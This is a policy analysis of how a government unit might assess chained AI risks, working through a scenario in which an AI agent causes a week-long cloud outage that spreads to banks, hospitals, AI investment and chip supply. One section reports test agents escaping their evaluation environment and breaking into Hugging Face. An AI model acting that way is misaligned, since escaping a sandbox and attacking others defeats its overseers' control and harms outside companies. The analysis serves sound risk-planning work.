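| How could attackers use AI against infrastructure? | Cyber agencies; Super Intelligence Force | – |
| What does research on AI show overall? | International AI Safety Report; UN panel, for non-military uses | – |
| How does AI worsen one particular emergency? | In Britain, the lead department for that emergency | – |
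| What if one AI supplier fails and banks, hospitals and water companies all lose it? | No one | Financial authorities study the banks; the UK register has digital resilience failure |
| How much does AI raise the chance of several emergencies at once? | No one | British departments each assess their own risk |
| What if AI reduces tax revenue just as a cyber attack requires emergency spending? | No one | The US Department of Labor receives the economic findings, and the Force studies attacks |
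| Could AI make a military crisis and a market crash worsen each other? | No one | *Converging Risks* covers military uses; the Bank of England tested a market shock |
| What if AI strains the electricity grid while more services come to depend on AI? | No one | The Chronic Risks Analysis mentions energy use; the UK register covers blackouts |

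## Testing a cross-domain unit on one AI deployment scenario

A week-long outage at a company that supplies both AI and cloud computing would raise several of these questions that no one is responsible for. The scenario below is illustrative, not a forecast, and assumes a British unit with the Cabinet Office's current powers.

An AI agent gets into the systems of a large provider and damages the software that manages customers' accounts. The provider closes its services while engineers work out what the agent changed, and most customers go without them for a week. Banks, hospitals and councils stop part of their work. Investors lose confidence in AI companies' future revenue, lenders lend less, and developers cancel data centres. The provider wants to rebuild on new machines, but a dispute over chip exports delays their delivery for months.

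### From an AI agent to a week without service

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing got out of their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI (2026) described this on 21 July as a security incident during model evaluation. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of tests. The incident is a real case of agents attacking another company, but it was a breach and not a long outage, so it supports only the start of the chain.

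Cloud outages have a longer record. Financial Express' *Microsoft, AWS, Google Cloud* (2026) cites a tracker from the vendor Control Plane, which counted 62 major outages at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft Azure, Google Cloud and Cloudflare between January 2020 and 10 November 2026. Eighteen were in 2026, and most of those the article describes ended within a day. The exceptions were at AWS data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. According to the tracker, drone strikes damaged them in March, and both incidents were still open eight months later.

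This record is a poor guide to a worldwide outage that lasts a week. Four companies over almost seven years make about 27 company-years. Even if none of them had such an outage in that time, the rate could plausibly be as high as about 11% a year for each company, using the statistical rule of thumb that divides three by the number of years without an event. At that rate, each company's chance of such an outage over five years would be more than 40%.

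Ordinary faults can also take a long time to fix. On 12 November, Outlook, Teams and other Microsoft services failed for over 24 hours, according to The Korea Times' *Microsoft restores service to Outlook, Teams after global outage* (2026). Microsoft blamed a network capacity upgrade and ruled out a cyber attack and AI, as Khaleej Times' *Can businesses rely on cloud services after Microsoft's global outage?* (2026) reported. During the recovery, some servers stopped responding again when traffic returned. Recovery would probably take much longer if engineers also had to search for changes made by an intruder.

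Power problems can start or prolong a data-centre outage. In October 2026 a Google data centre in London lost mains power, and a faulty controller kept the emergency generators from taking over when the batteries ran down. Power or cooling problems also caused long outages at Microsoft and Amazon that year. Data centres in turn add to the load on the grid. The International Energy Agency estimated in 2025 that they used about 1.5% of the world's electricity and would roughly double their consumption by 2030.

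### Which organisations would stop work

The Microsoft outage showed how much depends on one supplier. British police forces could not receive crime reports online, the National Pharmacy Association warned of delays to prescriptions, and a European bond repurchase had to be halted. Air India's flights kept running, and organisations that ran the same Microsoft software on their own servers were somewhat less affected.

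After an email outage, a unit could ask everyone affected how long they coped and what they used instead. That would be better evidence than a workshop, but losing an AI system could be harder to cope with than losing email. A hospital that can manage a day without email may not have enough staff to do by hand what an AI system has been doing for a year.

The best figures on AI itself come from finance. A survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority found third-party AI in 53% of "high-materiality" systems at British financial firms (Wraight, 2026, *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*). More than nine in ten banking executives told the consultancy KPMG (2026) that they could withstand a large AI disruption, yet about half had run only one scenario test and more than a quarter had run none. KPMG sells advice on this kind of problem,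 but it's hard to see how a bank could know that it can work without its AI if it has never tried.

A stoppage can also become a financial shock. In a speech to a London banking summit, Liz Oakes explained that an outage could disrupt payments or leave firms unable to post collateral and so miss margin calls. Their customers might then lose confidence and withdraw money. The Bank's market exercise of 2023–24 traced margin calls through the financial system but assumed that all computer systems were working.

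### Whether AI investment would fall

AI companies have borrowed so much that a loss of confidence could spread well beyond their shareholders. The Bank of England estimates that large technology firms will issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, and that their debts and off-balance-sheet commitments exceed $4 trillion (Morningstar, *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat*, 2026). In its November report, the Bank said this financing was increasingly "complex, circular and opaque" and made stress more likely to spread from one area to another.

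In July the Bank of England estimated that a sharp fall in AI shares could cut British GDP by up to 2.2 percentage points, as LBC's *Rapid AI advances increasing financial stability risks, Bank of England warns* (2026) reported. According to the Greek news site Reporter, about 36% of the loss would come through share prices and almost half through bond markets. In an economy of roughly £3 trillion, the maximum loss would be about £65 billion.

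There is much less evidence that an outage would set off such a fall. Microsoft's shares closed flat on 13 November, while its services were still failing. Companies on the Nasdaq exchange lost more than $4 trillion in value the following week, although prices later partly recovered. The Bank attributed the volatility to changing expectations about AI earnings, higher interest rates and other pressures, and did not mention Microsoft's servers.

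The timing could easily be a coincidence. If AI shares fall sharply twice a year for reasons unrelated to outages, the chance of such a fall in the month after any given outage is about 15%. Experts who estimate this link need to know how large a fall counts and how soon after the outage it must come, and they should say how likely such a fall would be without an outage.

An attack by an agent might frighten investors more than a failed upgrade did. AI shares had already swung on fears that development might slow, according to The Straits Times' *AI valuations could see ‘sharper correction’, Bank of England warns*. If regulators or the provider kept the service closed as a precaution, investors might expect the same at other AI companies. Still, the Bank of England found that the July fall in AI shares did not spread to core markets, so such a fall need not become a wider crisis.

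### The chip-export dispute

Governments already use chip exports as a political tool. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. In October 2025, after the Dutch government took control of the chipmaker Nexperia, China blocked exports from the company's Chinese plants, and some carmakers cut production.

This is still the weakest link in the scenario, because a cyber incident usually damages software and data, and the provider can often reuse its machines once engineers have cleaned them. A fall in AI investment would also leave other companies with chips they no longer wanted. In a causal-loop map, the arrow from falling investment to unwanted chips would dampen the shock. A dispute would do more harm if the provider had lost its buildings, as AWS did in the Gulf.

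The conflict in the Middle East damaged data centres in the Gulf, raised energy prices and contributed to higher interest rates, which make AI companies' debts more expensive. A war could therefore be a common cause of the outage, the market fall and the export dispute, a possibility that a simple chain leaves out.

### Owners, data and methods

The table sets out how a British unit might divide the work.

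| Link | Owner | Data needed | Who holds the data | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An agent causes a long outage | AI Security Institute; National Cyber Security Centre | Breaches during tests; recovery times | AI developers; cloud companies | Outage records and expert ranges |
| A power failure causes or prolongs it | Energy department | Grid connections; backup power | System operator; data-centre owners | Infrastructure network model |
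| Customers stop work | Financial regulators; a lead department for each other sector | Reliance on the provider; hours each can last without it | The customers | Two-round exercise |
| AI investment falls | Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee | Debts, shareholdings and collateral | Banks, funds and AI companies | Market stress test |
| A chip dispute delays recovery | Business department; Foreign Office | Stocks, orders and export plans | Chipmakers; cloud companies; foreign governments | Scenario workshop |

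Most of the owners already have staff on the subject. The business department, for example, has a new Supply Chains Centre, and the Foreign Office has a Geopolitical Impact Unit, according to the Cabinet Office. The cross-domain unit would mainly need to make sure they all assume the same outage length and share their results with each other.

The unit would also have to decide whether to score the incident over five years, as an accident, or over two, as an attack. An agent that breaks out of a test fits neither description well, because it carries out an attack that no person intended. The figures below use five years. If officials treated the incident as an attack and the annual chance stayed constant, the probability of the whole chain would fall by about 60%, because it would cover only two years.

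### Putting numbers in

Suppose the unit asks experts for ranges and gets these answers:

- a week-long outage of a widely used provider within five years: 2–10%
- a sharp fall in AI investment, given the outage: 10–40%
- a chip-export dispute that delays recovery, given both: 10–50%

These ranges are invented, but they are no wider than the disagreements in the 2022 forecasting tournament. Multiplying the low ends gives 0.02 × 0.10 × 0.10 = 0.0002, or 0.02%, and multiplying the high ends gives 0.10 × 0.40 × 0.50 = 0.02, or 2%, which is a hundred times higher. The range covers three of the five British likelihood bands.

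Using the middle of each range still leaves the likelihood score uncertain. The ordinary midpoints of the three ranges (6%, 25% and 30%) multiply to 0.45%, a score of 2. Midpoints on a logarithmic scale, which suit figures that differ by multiples, give 0.2%, exactly on the border between scores of 1 and 2.

The two extremes exaggerate the uncertainty, because all three groups of experts would have to be wrong in the same direction. If each range has a 90% chance of containing the true value and the errors are independent, the 90% range for the chain is roughly 0.05% to 0.8%, which covers two bands. But the errors may not be independent, because someone who underestimates how capable agents will become may underestimate both the outage and the panic after it.

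More research on one link would do little to narrow the estimate for the whole chain. If the experts narrowed their estimate for the outage to 4–6%, the chain would still range from 0.04% to 1.2%, again spanning three bands.

If the chain causes a loss of £65 billion, its expected cost is £13 million at the low end and £1.3 billion at the high end. A finance minister could use the first figure to justify doing almost nothing or the second to justify a large programme. The unit therefore can't use the result to rank this scenario against a flood or an epidemic.

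The calculation also covers only the worst path. According to the experts' figures, at least 60% of the long outages would not lead to a fall in investment. These outages would still close pharmacies and council offices, so the assessment should include them even if the rest of the chain turns out to be wrong.

### A measure that cuts several links

The unit can still compare ways to make the scenario less likely or less harmful. Suppose stricter separation between AI tests and live systems would cut the chance of the outage by 30%. The chance of the whole chain would then also fall by 30%, whether it started at 0.02% or 2%.

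Now suppose every essential service had a tested fallback, a second provider it had practised switching to. The first provider would be just as likely to fail, but more of its customers could keep working. Investors would see less lost revenue, so the chance of a market fall might drop by 25%. The first provider could also wait longer for new machines, so the chance of a dispute causing a harmful delay might drop by 20%. Together, these changes would cut the probability of the whole chain by 40% (0.75 × 0.80 = 0.60). The fallback would also help in the more common case where the markets hold up.

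These percentages are guesses too. If the fallback cut the probability of each of the two later links by only 10%, the probability of the whole chain would fall by 19%, and stricter separation would be the better choice for the same money. But engineers can measure part of the fallback's effect by switching off a supplier during an exercise and recording which services keep running.

The word "tested" matters here because a customer with contracts at two AI companies may depend on the same weak point through both. Ticong (2026) reported in *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages* that outages at ChatGPT, Claude and Grok overlapped for more than an hour on 3 September 2026. During the Microsoft failure in November, OpenAI and Anthropic both had trouble with the connectors that link their services to Microsoft's.

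The fallback could also run short of capacity. Suppose three providers each have 100 units of computing capacity and use 80. If one fails, its customers need 80 units, but the other two have only 40 to spare between them, so they cannot take half of the displaced work. The Bank's two-round method would reveal the shortage, and the unit could then ask who should get the spare capacity first.

Some companies avoid the switch by running on several clouds at once. The payments firm Form3 says its system does this and keeps payments moving when one cloud fails, according to The Paypers' *HM Treasury names five new UK CTPs*. Using several clouds costs more than using one, and a regulator would want to see a test before accepting Form3's claim.

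### Objections to assessing AI this way

Perhaps the most obvious objection is that AI changes faster than governments can assess it. Forecasts of what the largest AI companies will invest in 2028 rose from under $600 billion to over $1 trillion between December 2025 and July 2026, according to Reporter. An assessment that took a year to write would have been badly wrong about the amount of investment. But some parts of the map change slowly. A hospital's need for prescriptions doesn't change when a new model comes out. The unit could keep the map, date every figure and agree in advance which events require a new estimate, such as another agent breaking into a company or a supplier doubling its share of a sector. The Cabinet Office already updates its risk assessments on a rolling basis, so this would not need a new procedure.

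AI developers also hold much of the important evidence. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) says that OpenAI asked two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to analyse the breach, but only the events of 7–13 July. OpenAI itself disclosed warning signs from weeks earlier, which fell outside that period. Cloud companies also hold much of the evidence about their own failures, and Microsoft's detailed report on its November outage was still pending on 16 November.

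That is a serious obstacle for the first link but much less so for the rest. Customers know which services they rent and how long they can manage without them, so the unit could build most of the map from their answers and give the chance of an outage as a wide range. It would still have to disclose that the range depends partly on what developers chose to reveal.

Base rates are lacking for the catastrophe but not for smaller events of the same kind. The OECD entry *Major Outage Disrupts Anthropic's Claude AI Services* (2026) is one public record of such an event. IEEE ComSoc's *Ookla* summarizes an internet-measurement company's count of days on which users reported more than ten times the usual number of problems. Across four AI services, the count rose from 6 in the first quarter of 2025 to 51 in the same quarter of 2026. Claude accounted for 39 of the 51, so the total mostly reflects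 one fast-growing service.

Insurers can help estimate the losses. *Understanding insured losses from the October AWS cloud outage* (Ali, 2025) put the insured cost of a one-day AWS outage in the United States at about $22 million, with a 95% chance that it would not exceed $76 million. The estimate for Microsoft's outage a year later was $300–500 million worldwide. The unit can use such figures to check its estimates for short outages. They are a weak basis for estimating the cost of a week-long outage, because the cost per day probably rises as stocks, staff and patience run out.

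A public report that named the provider most likely to bring down British hospitals could also frighten investors and help an attacker choose a target. The unit could publish the total number of services without a tested fallback and send the names privately to those who can fix the problem. The Bank already publishes estimates such as the 2.2-point loss of GDP without saying which firms would fail. Much of the other information is public, since news reports listed the police forces and pharmacies that depended on Microsoft. Withholding names makes it harder for outsiders to find mistakes, so someone with clearance but no stake in the result should check the unit's work.

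The fear of political pressure is harder to answer. AI investment has supported growth, and a government that wants more data centres would prefer a low estimate, while a minister who wants to restrict AI companies would prefer a high one. The ranges are so wide that an official can move the result from 2% to 0.02% without using a figure that an expert would call absurd. Publishing each group's range and reasons would at least show where someone had chosen the end of a range that suited them, but it wouldn't prevent a government from appointing only experts who agree with it.

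### Within reach and out of reach

Some of this work could start now. The Cabinet Office could run a workshop on the scenario and ask every lead department which essential services rely on the provider, how many hours those services can run without it, and when anyone last tested a replacement. It could add the same questions to its planned index of how well critical infrastructure withstands cyber attacks, which was due for a pilot in 2026. The trade body UK Finance says the Bank is already considering AI scenarios for its cyber and operational tests. The Bank could use the unit's assumptions about how long the outage lasts.

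Financial regulators have also gained a way to get answers from suppliers. Since 13 July 2026 they have overseen "critical third parties", companies whose failure could disrupt many financial firms at once. The Bank of England's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties* (2026) names companies belonging to Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle as the first four. The Treasury added five more in November, but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is on the list. Under existing law, the Treasury could add an AI developer whose failure would threaten the financial system.

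The regulators can gather information from these companies and assess their resilience, but only for services the companies supply to finance, as Mondaq's *HM Treasury Makes First Designations Under UK CTP Regime* (2026) explains. Parliament would probably have to change the law before a unit could demand the same about hospitals, water companies and councils. The unit would also need new powers to make AI developers report serious incidents during tests, and to let outside reviewers decide which weeks to examine. An order to keep a working fallback would be a larger step, because customers or taxpayers would have to pay for the fallback.

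A unit could find out whether a hospital's second AI supplier rents computers from the first. But no law would let it know how a model that hasn't been built will behave, or whether a foreign leader will block chip exports during a crisis. It also couldn't produce one dependable probability for the whole chain.
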